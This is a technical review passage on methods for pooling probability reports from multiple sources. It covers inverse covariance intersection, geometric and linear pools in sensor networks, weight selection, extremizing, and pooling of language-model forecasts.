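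Ajgl and Straka found that the guarantee of inverse covariance intersection can also fail if a source overstates its variance to be safe, if a system reuses estimates, or if the quantity changes over time. Overstating a variance is normally harmless, and covariance intersection tolerates it. The inverse rule, however, uses the stated variances to calculate the most evidence the sources could share. An overstated variance makes that maximum too low, so the rule subtracts too little.

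Ajgl and Straka also tried the opposite assumption, that the two errors contain a common noise term plus independent noise, and found that the best guaranteed covariance was no better than that of covariance intersection. They call phrases such as "common information" "rather slang words than technical terms", because neither common information nor common noise produces a simple correlation pattern once the system evolves over time.

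Noack and colleagues extended the inverse rule to densities of any shape by constructing a density for the common evidence and dividing the product of the reports by it. In their example with the humps at −2 and +2, the result is close to the correct answer. But when two sources send identical two-peaked reports, which might rest on exactly the same evidence, this method gives a result more confident than either report, while the geometric pool would return the report unchanged.

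Sharma and colleagues proposed the *harmonic mean density*, which uses the linear pool to represent the common evidence:

q(x) = c · p₁(x) p₂(x) ÷ [(1 − w) p₁(x) + w p₂(x)]

Part of the motivation was computational, because trackers have to approximate the geometric pool of two Gaussian mixtures. One accurate approximation took six times as much computation as the simplest. Sharma and colleagues replace the linear pool in the denominator with a single Gaussian, which makes the division exact. In their simulations of tracking manoeuvring targets in two and three dimensions, the harmonic rule had a lower root-mean-square error than the other conservative rules, and its stated covariances remained large enough.

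The example with two estimates of variance 1 helps explain this result. If the Gaussian in the denominator has the linear pool's mean and variance, the harmonic rule's variance is 1 when the estimates coincide, 0.67 when they are 2 apart and 0.54 when they are 5 apart. Sources that share most of their evidence would produce estimates that are close together, so a wide gap suggests that the evidence is largely separate. When the errors are independent, the harmonic rule's variance averages 0.83, which is closer to the true 0.5 than the geometric pool's 1. Its average variance also stays above the true error variance for every correlation between the errors.

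All of this assumes both sources are working properly. If one sensor is broken, a gap of 5 is a warning, but under the harmonic rule it increases confidence. Without the Gaussian approximation, the rule can produce more confidence than independent evidence would justify. For the detectives who reported (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the harmonic mean gives suspect B 47%. The multiplicative pool, which assumes that all their evidence is private and that the prior is even, gives B only 43%.

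## What happens when reports circulate through a network?

So far, pooling has been a single step in which someone collects all the reports and combines them. Many sensor networks have no central computer to do this. Instead, each *node* (a sensor, or a relay that only passes messages on) combines its report with those of its neighbours, sends out the result, and repeats this so that information from distant nodes can reach it. A node's own report can then come back to it mixed with other reports, and the node cannot distinguish it from new evidence.

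### How a report returns to its author

Suppose node A reports p and node B reports q. A sends p to B, B combines it with q and sends the result back, and A combines that with p. If the nodes multiply, B gets pq and A gets p × pq = p²q, leaving out the rescaling. A's evidence now counts twice, although neither node has made a new observation. If the nodes use the geometric pool with equal weights, B gets p^(1/2) q^(1/2), and A gets

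p^(1/2) × (p^(1/2) q^(1/2))^(1/2) = p^(3/4) q^(1/4)

A's report still enters by two routes, with exponents of 1/2 and 1/4, but together they come to less than one.

The difference grows if the nodes keep exchanging messages. Suppose the prior is 50%, A has evidence that puts a claim at 60%, and B has no evidence and reports 50%, so the right answer is 60%. The table shows A's probability for the claim after each reply from B.

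| Messages back from B | Multiplying: exponents on p and q | A's probability | Geometric pool: exponents on p and q | A's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 69% | 3/4 and 1/4 | 58% |
| 2 | 5 and 3 | 88% | 11/16 and 5/16 | 57% |
| 3 | 13 and 8 | 99.5% | 43/64 and 21/64 | 57% |

With multiplication, A becomes almost certain by exchanging reports with a node that has no information. With the geometric pool, the exponents settle at 2/3 for A's report and 1/3 for B's, and A's is larger only because A sent its report first. If both nodes had sent their reports simultaneously, each would have held p^(1/2) q^(1/2) after one exchange, and further exchanges would have changed nothing.

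A channel filter, which keeps a record of what has passed over a link, can prevent double-counting between two nodes that multiply their distributions, but it fails in a ring of three. If A sends to B, B to C and C to A, then A's report returns over a link that A never used to send it, so the record on that link doesn't reveal the repetition. Engineers call this unwitting reuse "data incest", a term Fantacci also uses.

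### Exponents after any number of rounds

Battistelli and colleagues give a general argument that geometric pooling avoids double-counting in any network. In each round, node i replaces its report with a geometric pool of its own report and its neighbours', giving node j's report the weight wᵢⱼ. The weight is zero if i does not receive j's report, and the weights that i uses sum to one. These weights form a square matrix W, with one row for each receiving node.

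After one round, the exponents on the original reports at node i are row i of W. In the second round, node i pools reports that are themselves pools, so the exponent on node j's original report is

wᵢ₁w₁ⱼ + wᵢ₂w₂ⱼ + … + wᵢₙwₙⱼ

with one term for each node through which the report could have travelled. This is the rule for multiplying matrices, so the exponents after two rounds are row i of W², and after k rounds they are row i of W^k. The row still sums to one. Adding the expression above over all j gives wᵢ₁ + … + wᵢₙ, because each row of W sums to one, and that total is one as well. Each node therefore always holds a geometric pool of the original reports, and by the exponent rule no item of evidence can count more than once, however many loops the network has.

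In a line of three nodes, A and C can each talk only to B. Battistelli and colleagues suggest *Metropolis weights*, under which two neighbours weight each other's reports by one divided by the larger of their neighbour counts, with each node counted as its own neighbour. Each node gives the remaining weight to its own report. B has three neighbours and the others have two, so every link gets a weight of 1/3, A and C keep 2/3, and B keeps 1/3. The exponents at node A then change as follows.

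| Rounds | A's report | B's report | C's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

All three nodes approach the equal-weight pool of the original reports. Battistelli and colleagues state that this is guaranteed if W is *primitive* and *doubly stochastic*. Primitive means that there is some single number of rounds after which every node's original report has reached every other node. Doubly stochastic means that each of W's rows and columns sums to one.

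Each column of W^k lists the exponents that the nodes give to one report after k rounds. Each further round replaces every entry in the column with a weighted average of the old entries, so the largest cannot rise and the smallest cannot fall. If W is primitive, the gap between them shrinks to zero and all the nodes agree. If W is also doubly stochastic, the column always sums to one, so its entries converge to 1/n.

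Each condition can fail in a simple network. Two nodes that swap reports and keep nothing of their own will swap forever. In the line of three, if each node weights itself and its neighbours equally, the columns no longer sum to one. The nodes still converge, but on exponents of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, which favour B because it is in the middle. Metropolis weights avoid this because the weight on a link is the same in both directions. Each node can calculate them from its own neighbour count and its neighbours' counts, without the layout of the network.

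The same algebra works for linear pooling, in which the nodes average their probabilities instead of multiplying powers of them. After k rounds, node i's coefficients on the original reports are again row i of W^k, which sums to one. *Fusion of labeled RFS densities with minimum information loss* accordingly describes both rules as immune to double-counting, so loops in the network are no reason to prefer one to the other.

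### Learning while new evidence arrives

The two pools do differ when nodes make new observations between rounds. Researchers in *social learning* study networks in which, at each step, every node makes a private observation, updates its report by Bayes' rule, and pools it with its neighbours' reports. The standard performance measure is how fast the odds of the truth against a wrong answer grow.

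Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate (2014), in *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, worked out this speed for geometric pooling. At each step, an agent adds its new log-likelihood ratio to its log-odds and then averages its log-odds with its neighbours'. An old observation therefore ends up with an exponent equal to its agent's long-run influence, vⱼ, which is 1/n for every agent if W is doubly stochastic. On average, the log-odds of the truth against a wrong answer grow at each step by

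v₁D₁ + … + vₙDₙ

where Dⱼ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of agent j's observations under the truth and under the wrong answer. It equals the average log-likelihood ratio that agent j would gain per step by working alone.

A network can find the truth even if no agent can find it alone. In an example from Lalitha and colleagues, four hypotheses form a two-by-two grid. One agent's observations reveal only the column that contains the truth, and another's reveal only the row. Together they can rule out every wrong hypothesis. But the column agent's evidence is weighted by its influence, so if the two agents have equal influence, the network rules out the wrong column half as fast as the column agent would alone.

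Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference*, proved that agents who repeatedly pool linearly also learn the truth exponentially fast, all at the same rate, but that geometric pooling is at least as fast. Under a condition on how well the network is connected, the speeds are equal only if all the agents observe the same data. Lalitha and colleagues had also proved that their rule was strictly faster than earlier linear rules.

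A small example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose two agents pool with equal weights at every step, and each observation points to the truth 75% of the time. When the agents are already nearly sure, an observation that points to the truth divides the small probability of the wrong answer by 3, and a misleading one multiplies it by 3. If one agent gets a correct observation and the other a misleading one, the linear pool multiplies the probability of the wrong answer by (1/3 + 3)/2 = 5/3, while the geometric pool leaves it unchanged, since √(1/3 × 3) = 1. In general, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, with equality only when all the numbers are the same. The table gives the long-run growth in the log-odds of the truth, in nats per step.

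| | Independent observations | Both see the same observation |
|---|---|---|
| One person with all the data | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Geometric pool | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Linear pool | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The geometric pool learns at the same speed in both columns because its rate depends only on the distribution of each agent's own observations, not on how the agents' observations are related. That speed is the best possible when the agents see the same thing. When their observations are independent, two agents learn only half as fast as they could, and n agents learn 1/n as fast. The linear pool is slower still, so Kayaalp and colleagues' result favours the geometric pool but doesn't show that it is efficient.

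Kayaalp and colleagues also note a risk in geometric pooling, the faster rule. If one source gives a hypothesis zero probability, the pool does too, and repeated pooling spreads that zero to every agent in a connected network. They suggest that the linear pool may therefore be more robust against an attacker who controls some of the agents.

### What tracking loses when nodes pool whole reports

Tracking a moving object follows the same cycle. At each interval, a node predicts where the object should be, updates the prediction with its own measurement if it has one, and then exchanges reports for one or more rounds. Engineers prefer few rounds because transmitting uses most of a sensor's energy.

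The prediction already contains what the nodes pooled at earlier intervals, so it is mostly shared and should get an exponent of one. The new measurements are private, so each should also get an exponent of one. But pooling the whole reports geometrically gives each measurement an exponent of about 1/n once the rounds have converged. Fantacci therefore notes that this method cannot recover the result of processing all the data centrally, even with unlimited rounds.

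An alternative is to pool only the likelihoods of the new measurements, raise the result to the power n to undo the averaging, and then update the prediction. Here n is the number of nodes. With enough rounds this gives the central answer, but with few rounds the result can be far off. In the line of three nodes, A's exponents after one round are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Multiplying them by 3 gives 2, 1 and 0, so A counts its own measurement twice and leaves out C's.

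Fantacci proposes a compromise that pools the predictions and the likelihoods separately. The exponents on the predictions still sum to one, while each node scales up the exponents on the likelihoods until the largest reaches one. After two rounds in the line of three, A's likelihood exponents of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11 become 1, 0.6 and 0.2. No measurement counts more than once, and more of the private evidence is kept. The compromise needs roughly twice as much data in each message, and it assumes that the sensors' new measurements are independent.

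Fantacci compared the three methods in 1,000 simulated trials on a network of ten sensors and 50 relay nodes. The sensors measured only their distance from the object, with an error standard deviation of 100 metres. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in metres, averaged over nodes and trials, after the initial period in which the nodes locate the object.

| Rounds per interval | Whole reports | Likelihoods only | Predictions and likelihoods separately |
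|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 513 | diverged | 332 |
| 3 | 389 | diverged | 198 |
| 5 | 358 | 134 | 170 |
| 15 | 318 | 94 | 122 |

Pooling whole reports worked from the first round, but extra rounds helped it much less than they helped the other methods. The 50 relays make this disadvantage severe because they hold no measurements but still receive a share of the weight, so each measurement's exponent tends towards 1/60. At that exponent, all ten sensors together add about a sixth as much evidence per interval as one sensor would by updating on its own measurement.

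A harder test had 300 trials with a target that turned sharply and reached 300 metres per second. Four sensors measured the target's bearing to within about 1 degree, four measured its distance to within about 100 metres, and four relays connected them across an area 50 kilometres square. Because the target could turn, each node ran five motion models with different turning rates and pooled both the position estimates and the model probabilities. A central computer with all the measurements had an average error of 446 metres. When nodes pooled their whole reports, the error was 960 metres after one round and 781 metres after two.

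The method that pooled only likelihoods diverged at every number of rounds Fantacci tried, from one to five. Even with the relays removed, it needed 80 rounds per interval to keep track of the target. A single bearing or distance does not fix a position, so a node that receives data from only one or two sensors cannot locate the target from the new measurements alone. Pooling whole reports avoids this because a neighbour's report also includes information it received earlier from other nodes.

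Battistelli and Chisci proved a version of this advantage. For a system with linear dynamics, pooling whole reports keeps the mean squared error bounded at every node, with any number of rounds, provided the network is connected and its sensors can together determine the object's state. The proof does not cover nonlinear sensors or a target that switches between kinds of motion, so the evidence for those cases is experimental. It also shows only that the error stays bounded, so the error could still be twice that of a central computer.

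### More rounds can make the pool worse

When the network must also estimate how many objects there are, getting closer to the equal-weight geometric pool does not always improve the results. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, when sensors detected each target only half the time, geometric pooling did worse than no sharing, and five rounds of sharing did worse than one.

Gao and colleagues explain that the more sensors a node receives reports from, the more likely it is that at least one has missed the target, which lowers the pooled density at the target's location. If each sensor independently detects a target half the time, three sensors will all detect it one time in eight, and ten will all detect it about one time in a thousand.

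In the case study by Battistelli and colleagues, seven sensors tracked five targets over 100 trials, with a single round of geometric pooling per interval. Detection was easy, since each sensor detected a target 99% of the time. Two of the three ways of representing the targets gave accurate counts. The paper omits results for the simplest, which treats the number of targets as a Poisson variable, because it performed too poorly.

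The trade-off between missed detections and false alarms also appears outside tracking. *Differentially Private Distributed Inference for Multicenter Clinical Studies* (Papachristou and Rahimian, 2024) considers hospitals that test a treatment together without sharing patient records. The hospitals exchange statistics with random noise added to protect privacy, and they repeat the exchange several times because the noise can make any one result misleading. Arithmetic averaging of the results limits the rate of missed effects, which suits screening, while geometric averaging limits the rate of false positives, which suits regulatory decisions.

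### Robots that meet only occasionally

Abdelnaby and colleagues tested belief merging in 32,400 simulated searches, in which two or three robots looked for a target on a grid of up to 10,000 cells. Each robot could sense only its current cell, where it missed a target 20% of the time and reported a target in an empty cell 10% of the time. In most trials, the robots could communicate only at intervals of 5 to 500 steps, when they merged their probability maps and each replaced its own with the merged one. A search succeeded if a robot found the target within 2,500 steps.

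The linear pool succeeded in 86% of searches on average and the geometric pool in 75%. These averages include searches without communication, where the merging rule cannot matter, so the difference is probably larger in searches with communication.

The likely reason is that a sighting by one robot is private evidence, and the geometric pool greatly weakens it when the other robots have no evidence about that cell. Suppose two robots start with uniform maps of 10,000 cells, and one of them detects the target three times in the same cell. Each detection has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, so that robot gives the cell a probability of 4.9%. If the other robot's map is still uniform, 4.9% is also the correct probability for the team. The linear pool gives 2.4% and the geometric pool only 0.2%, which may not be enough to send a robot back to look.

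The linear pool preserves false sightings just as well as true ones, so Abdelnaby and colleagues also tried a version that gives each robot more weight in the cells it has visited most. With the original sensors, this version did about as well as the ordinary linear pool. In further simulations with worse sensors, which missed the target 30% of the time and gave false alarms 20% of the time, it succeeded in 88% of searches, compared with 77% for the ordinary pool.

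The multiplicative pool, rather than either of these pools, is the natural rule for this problem, but Abdelnaby and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. After each merge, every robot holds the same map, so that map is a known common prior, and whatever the robots observe before the next merge is private. The multiplicative pool is therefore exactly right for a target that stays put. With two robots, it multiplies their new maps and divides by the last merged one, so each robot only needs to keep a copy of that map. The rule depends on all the robots merging at the same moment. If they met in pairs, one robot's observations could reach another through a third, and dividing by the last map a pair had shared would no longer remove everything they had in common.

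## How should the weights be chosen, and should they sum to one?

Choosing weights means deciding how to divide influence among the sources and how large the total should be. Minimising a weighted sum of information gains always gives exponents that sum to one. For well-calibrated sources, a total of one is right when they all hold the same evidence and too small when each has evidence of its own. Forecasters have often improved their scores by using a larger total.

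### Weights that depend only on the reports

Equal weights need no data and keep the geometric pool's guarantee under the logarithmic score, but the best source may still beat the pool. *Pooling Probability Distributions and the Partial Information Decomposition* (van Enk, 2023) gives an example with two sources, Alice and Bob, who each see a different yes-or-no clue about an event that happens 10% of the time. Alice's average penalty under the logarithmic score is 0.45 bits and Bob's is 0.321. The equal-weight pool's penalty is 0.344, which is worse than Bob's alone. Giving Alice a weight of 0.12 lowers the pool's penalty to 0.319, slightly better than Bob's.

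Finding the weight of 0.12 requires knowing how often each combination of clues and outcome occurs. Van Enk also suggests a simpler rule that makes a source's weight proportional to 2^(−H), where H is the source's average uncertainty in bits. Here that rule gives Alice a weight of 0.48, which is too close to one half to help.

Engineers often choose the weights that make the pooled estimate as certain as possible, for example by minimising its entropy. If the reports are Gaussian and the weights depend only on the stated covariances, the guarantee of covariance intersection still holds. But on a yes-or-no question, this method always gives all the weight to the most confident source. Reports of 50% and 99% pool to 99%, even if the 99% is unjustified. *Minimum information loss fusion in distributed sensor networks* (Clarke, 2016) proposes minimising information loss instead of entropy, and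 its preliminary results suggest that this keeps the information that only one source has.

Some statisticians choose the weights that maximise the pool's entropy, because they think a pooler who knows nothing about the sources' reliability should claim as little as possible. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, applied this to an old example in which four experts estimate the chance that a piece of equipment survives a test. Each expert's estimate is a distribution, and the four means are 95%, 80%, 90% and 70%. Maximum entropy gives all the weight to the 70% expert, whose distribution is the most spread out. When the equipment was tested, nine out of ten units survived. The 70% expert's distribution gave that result a probability of 0.163, while the equal-weight pool gave it 0.254.

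The Chernoff weights described earlier also need only the reports, and they too ignore how much each source knows.

### Learning the weights from results

Carvalho and colleagues prefer to treat the weights as unknown and learn them by Bayes' rule. They start with a probability distribution over the possible sets of weights. Each set gives a different pool, which assigns some probability to the observed data. Bayes' rule then shifts probability toward the sets that made the data more probable.

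In the equipment example, the starting distribution treated the four experts alike, and the ten trials barely changed the average weights, which became 0.26, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.23. Carvalho and colleagues then simulated three experts whose estimates of a success rate averaged 10%, 50% and 90%, with data in which half the trials succeeded. After 10,000 trials the weights favoured the 50% expert but remained substantially uncertain.

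More trials cannot remove this uncertainty, because they all concern the same success rate. Once the trials have established that rate, the pooler has in effect seen each expert answer one question, and learning who is reliable requires many different questions.

Uncertainty about the weights may not matter much if the reports lead to similar conclusions. Carvalho and colleagues reanalysed a study of bowhead whales that pooled two distributions for the 1993 population, one implied by a model of population growth and the other assessed separately. The original study fixed both weights at one half. When Carvalho and colleagues estimated the weights from the data, the weight on the model had an average of 0.40 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.91, but the conclusions about the whales hardly changed.

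When there are many questions, a pooler can adjust the weights after each one resolves. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, designed a method for doing this with the geometric pool and the logarithmic score. They measure its *regret*, which is its total penalty over T questions minus the penalty of the best fixed weights chosen with all the answers known. They prove that the expected regret grows no faster than a constant times √T log T, so the bound on regret per question shrinks about fivefold between 100 questions and 10,000.

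The guarantee requires calibrated sources. Otherwise, a single question could give any method a large penalty that it never makes up. Suppose the method starts by giving source 1 at least half the weight. Source 1 then assigns an outcome probability e^(−T), source 2 assigns it 50%, and it happens. The pool's penalty is at least about T/2. If source 2 is perfect from then on, the best fixed weights would have had a total penalty below 1, and the method can never make up the difference. A calibrated source would almost never make such a mistake, because outcomes to which it assigns probability e^(−T) happen only that often. The guarantee still holds under some miscalibration, provided that no source understates a probability by more than a constant factor.

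The method must also set its weights before it receives the reports. Otherwise it could choose weights that give almost any answer between the reports, such as the linear pool's 70% for reports of 90% and 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden compare the method only with other weights that sum to one, so the method can have low regret and still be much less confident than the evidence justifies.

### The total weight depends on the overlap

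The right total can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose that a yes-or-no question has even prior odds and that each of n sources sees a noisy signal. The signals average μ if the answer is "yes" and −μ if it is "no", and the noise in each follows a bell curve with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that source i should report after seeing the signal xᵢ are

[(xᵢ + μ)² − (xᵢ − μ)²] ÷ 2σ² = 2μxᵢ/σ²

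Now suppose that the noise in any two signals has correlation ρ. The average of the signals, x̄, still has a mean of μ or −μ, but its noise has the variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

The differences between the signals contain only noise. Because the sources are equally reliable and equally correlated, this noise is independent of the noise in x̄. The differences therefore provide no evidence about the answer, and x̄ contains everything that matters. Replacing σ² in the first formula with the variance of x̄ gives

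correct log-odds = (2μx̄/σ²) × n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The expression in round brackets is the average of the sources' log-odds, which is the log-odds given by the equal-weight geometric pool. The factor n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] is therefore the right total weight. The table shows this weight and the resulting probability when every source reports 80%.

| Correlation ρ | 2 sources | 10 sources | Limit for many sources |
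|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 (94%) | 10 (over 99.99%) | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.67 (91%) | 3.57 (99.3%) | 5 (99.9%) |
| 0.5 | 1.33 (86%) | 1.82 (93%) | 2 (94%) |
| 1 | 1 (80%) | 1 (80%) | 1 (80%) |

The weights should sum to one only when the signals are identical. When the correlation ρ between signals is zero, the weights sum to n, which gives the multiplicative pool. For ρ between zero and one, the sum approaches 1/ρ as the number of sources grows, so at ρ = 0.5, any number of sources together provide no more evidence than two independent ones.

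The formula also works fairly well for signals that are not normally distributed. In the earlier simulation of partly shared evidence by Tammet and colleagues, the two sources' log-odds have a correlation of 0.58 given the answer, so the formula gives a total weight of 1.27, or 0.63 per source. The best exponent they tried was 0.6.

If the sources are not equally reliable, the correct weights can be very uneven. For example, if one source's signal is twice as strong as the other's, relative to its noise, and the correlation is 0.5, the correct weights are one and zero, because the weaker signal is equivalent to the stronger signal with extra noise added. At higher correlations, the weaker source's correct weight is negative, because its report is useful mainly for estimating the noise that the two sources share.

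### Extremizing

Forecasters who combine the opinions of a crowd often multiply the pooled log-odds by a factor a greater than one, which moves the probability closer to 0 or 1. They call this *extremizing*. With a = 2.5, for example, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 89%. Extremizing a geometric pool whose weights sum to one is the same as scaling the weights so that they sum to a.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues found in a study of international events that values of a above one made crowd forecasts more accurate, and they explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One reason applies only to the linear pool. Suppose the right forecast is 99% and two people misjudge the log-odds by 2 in opposite directions, giving forecasts of 99.9% and 93%. The linear pool gives 96.5%, or odds of 27 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, because there is much more room for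 error below 99% than above it. The geometric pool gives exactly 99%.

This did not explain why extremizing also improved the median forecast, which such errors should not affect. Baron and colleagues' other reason is that sensible forecasters allow for what they do not know. Someone with one strong piece of evidence may still say 60%, because the evidence they have not seen might point the other way. This caution makes each person's forecast more accurate, but when many people with different evidence all say 60%, the group has reason to be much more confident. In Baron and colleagues' model, each forecaster multiplies their log-odds by a factor c < 1, and setting a = 1/c corrects for this. The correction has the same form as 1/ρ, the limit for a large group.

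The model suggests that the best a for the median reflects only the forecasters' caution, so any further adjustment the mean needs must come from random error. It also implies that forecasts from people who know everything relevant should need no extremizing. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best a was below one, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. In their data, averaging the log-odds seemed to do slightly better than averaging probabilities, even though forecasts close to 0 and 1 are awkward to convert to log-odds.

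A related paper by Satopää, Baron and others, also from 2014, tested an extremized geometric pool on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online post that reviews the paper, reports that this rule had a better Brier score than the mean, the median, the ordinary geometric pool and an adjusted linear pool. The *Brier score*, which is the quadratic score for yes-or-no questions, is the average squared error of the forecast, so lower is better. The estimate of the best factor lay between 1.161 and 3.921, a wide range that turns a pooled forecast of 80% into 83% at one end and 99.6% at the other. The real forecasts did not fit the statistical assumptions behind the rule, so the evidence for it is its accuracy.

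*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, another online post, objects that the factor is an extra number for the pooler to choose. A factor that suits one set of questions may not suit another. For example, forecasters who can see one another's predictions share more information than those who work alone, so their predictions probably need a smaller factor.

Extremizing should also move the forecast away from the prior probability, which need not be 50%. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 10%, and two people with private evidence both report 20%. Each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, so the correct probability is 36%. Doubling the average log-odds instead gives 6%, because 20% is below one half. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) explains that adding log-odds without subtracting the prior counts the prior twice. The correct procedure is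 to subtract the prior log-odds from each report's log-odds, multiply the average difference by the total weight, and add the prior log-odds back once.

### Tests with language models

Several recent tests combine forecasts by large language models, which can all answer the same thousands of questions. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested 70 language-model forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events. They sorted the forecasters into 16 groups, some of which overlapped, each with more than 1,000 questions in common, and asked whether two weaker models could match the strongest one in their group. For both linear and log-odds pooling, they learned the weights from separate training data and did not require them to sum to one.

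With learned linear pooling, some pair of weaker models outperformed the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups, and some pair came within 5% of its Brier score in all 16. With about 70 pairs per group (1,121 in total), this shows that a good pair usually exists, not that a typical pair would do as well. Learning the weights mattered, but adding more models did not consistently help. The correlation formula suggests why. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from two models to ten raises the right total weight only from 1.33 to 1.82.

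Other work that Peng and colleagues review supports the same conclusion. Aitchison and others (2026) found that the strongest models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so a weaker but different model may add more to a pool than another strong one. Douven (2026) compared ways of combining fifteen language models and found that learned methods, including logistic regression, beat both the individual models and the classical pooling rules. Logistic regression fits a weight to each source without constraining the sum of the weights.

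These results do not show that averaging log-odds beats averaging probabilities. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combined repeated forecasts by the same system and found neither method consistently better. A comparison can also depend on the score, since the geometric pool's guarantee does not extend to the Brier score. If two forecasts give 50% and 99% to an event that does not happen, the geometric pool's Brier score is 0.83, which is worse than the forecasts' average score of 0.62, while the linear pool scores 0.56.

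The linear pool can also be underconfident when its weights sum to one. If two calibrated people with private evidence and an even prior both give an event an 80% chance, the linear pool also gives 80%, although the event happens 94% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that linear pools of calibrated forecasts can need recalibration for this reason, so a fair comparison of linear and geometric pools should allow both to be extremized.

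### The cost of using the wrong rule

Nobody knows the correct probability for real forecasts, so a test can only compare scores. Tammet and colleagues simulated situations where they knew the correct probability, running 100,000 rounds of each. The table lists the losses already mentioned with the others, in bits per round relative to the correct probability.

| Where the two reports come from | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Multiplicative pool |
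|---|---|---|---|
| One of two cases applies, and nobody knows which | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Private evidence, accurately reported | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Private evidence, with log-odds exaggerated twofold | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

The geometric pool's worst loss is the smallest of the three, though this depends on the choice of situations. With private evidence, the linear pool would leave the gambler in the simulation with 1/478 as much money after 100 rounds as the correct probability would. With a prior of 30%, multiplying the reports without dividing out the prior lost 0.056 bits per round.

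Counting right and wrong answers at the 50% threshold would reveal none of these losses, because the three rules always agree there. To measure the effect on decisions, Tammet and colleagues simulated a system that must send an answer for human review or release it unchecked. If a review costs 20% as much as releasing a faulty answer, the system should order one whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 20%. Suppose two sources, each with private evidence and an even prior, report a 30% chance of a fault. The linear and geometric pools both give 30%, so the system orders a review. The correct probability is 16%, so it should have released the answer.

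In the simulation with private evidence, a system that used the correct probability had an average avoidable cost of 0.165 per answer at this review price. Avoidable cost is the excess over what someone who knew the faults in advance would incur, in units of the cost of releasing one faulty answer. Averaging the reports raised the average cost to as much as 0.182. When a review cost half as much as a released fault, the threshold was 50% and the rules' costs were identical to four decimal places.

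The logarithmic score combines the extra losses at every threshold, giving the most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, while the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The two scores can therefore rank pooling rules differently. Many forecasting studies use only the Brier score, so they are less informative about decisions that depend on very small probabilities.

### When the correlation is unknown

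Poolers rarely know the ρ in the correlation formula, but they can estimate the total weight from past questions by choosing the factor that would have given the best score. For a large crowd, the formula implies that ρ is about one divided by that factor. The range from 1.161 to 3.921 would correspond to correlations from 0.86 down to 0.26.

This estimate does not separate overlap from miscalibration, since a total weight of one is right both when two sources have identical evidence and when they have private evidence that each exaggerates twofold. It is therefore better to correct each source's exaggeration first, using that source's own record. Tammet and colleagues simulated one source that doubled its log-odds and another that halved them. Separate weights of ½ and 2 recovered the correct probability and earned 0.380 bits per round, while the best common weight earned 0.280.

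A pooler with individual records can also estimate ρ directly. In the Gaussian model, a source's log-odds are a multiple of its signal, so ρ is the correlation between two sources' log-odds among questions with the same answer. This estimate is imprecise. With 100 such questions and a true correlation of 0.5, it would typically fall between 0.35 and 0.65. For ten sources who all say 80%, a ρ of 0.35 gives a pooled probability of 97%, while a ρ of 0.65 gives 88%. The estimate may also be too high, because even sources with separate evidence tend to be confident on the same easy questions.

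If there are no records, an intermediate total weight limits the possible loss. For example, with two reports of 80% and an even prior, the correct probability might be anywhere from 80% to 94% if ρ might be anywhere from 0 to 1. A total weight of one loses 0.081 nats when the evidence is private, and a total of two loses 0.115 nats when it is identical. A total of 1.4 gives 87% and never loses more than about 0.025 nats.

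Often the pooler knows something about where the overlap lies, even without knowing its size. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, which deals with language models that read many documents, suggests grouping sources that have a common origin, such as the same author. Within each group, the pooler adds up the sources' log-likelihood ratios and multiplies the total by

1 ÷ [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

where m is the number of sources in the group. The groups' results are then added to the prior log-odds. If ρ is zero, every source counts in full, and if ρ is one, each group counts as a single source.

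Suppose the prior is even, five people who read the same article say 80%, and a sixth with independent evidence says 20%. The article and the sixth person's evidence are equally strong and cancel out, so the right answer is 50%. Discounting the five readers so that together they count as one person gives this answer. The equal-weight geometric pool gives 72%, because it gives the article five sixths of the weight. A single discount for all six people, based on their average correlation of two thirds, does even worse, at 78%.

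For equally reliable Gaussian signals, the discount is the correlation formula applied to each group, so it is exact for every value of ρ, although Wu describes it as a heuristic that is exact only when ρ is zero or one. Wu has not tested it, and how well it works for real documents or forecasters is still unknown.

Van Enk proposes a similar adjustment for weights that sum to one. If two of three sources hold the same information and the third holds independent information, the weights should be ¼, ¼ and ½. This gives the two bodies of evidence equal influence but leaves the pool underconfident. If all three sources give 80%, so does the pool, while the correct probability from an even prior is 94%. Doubling the weights to ½, ½ and 1 gives 94%, because the total weight should equal the number of independent bodies of evidence, which is two.
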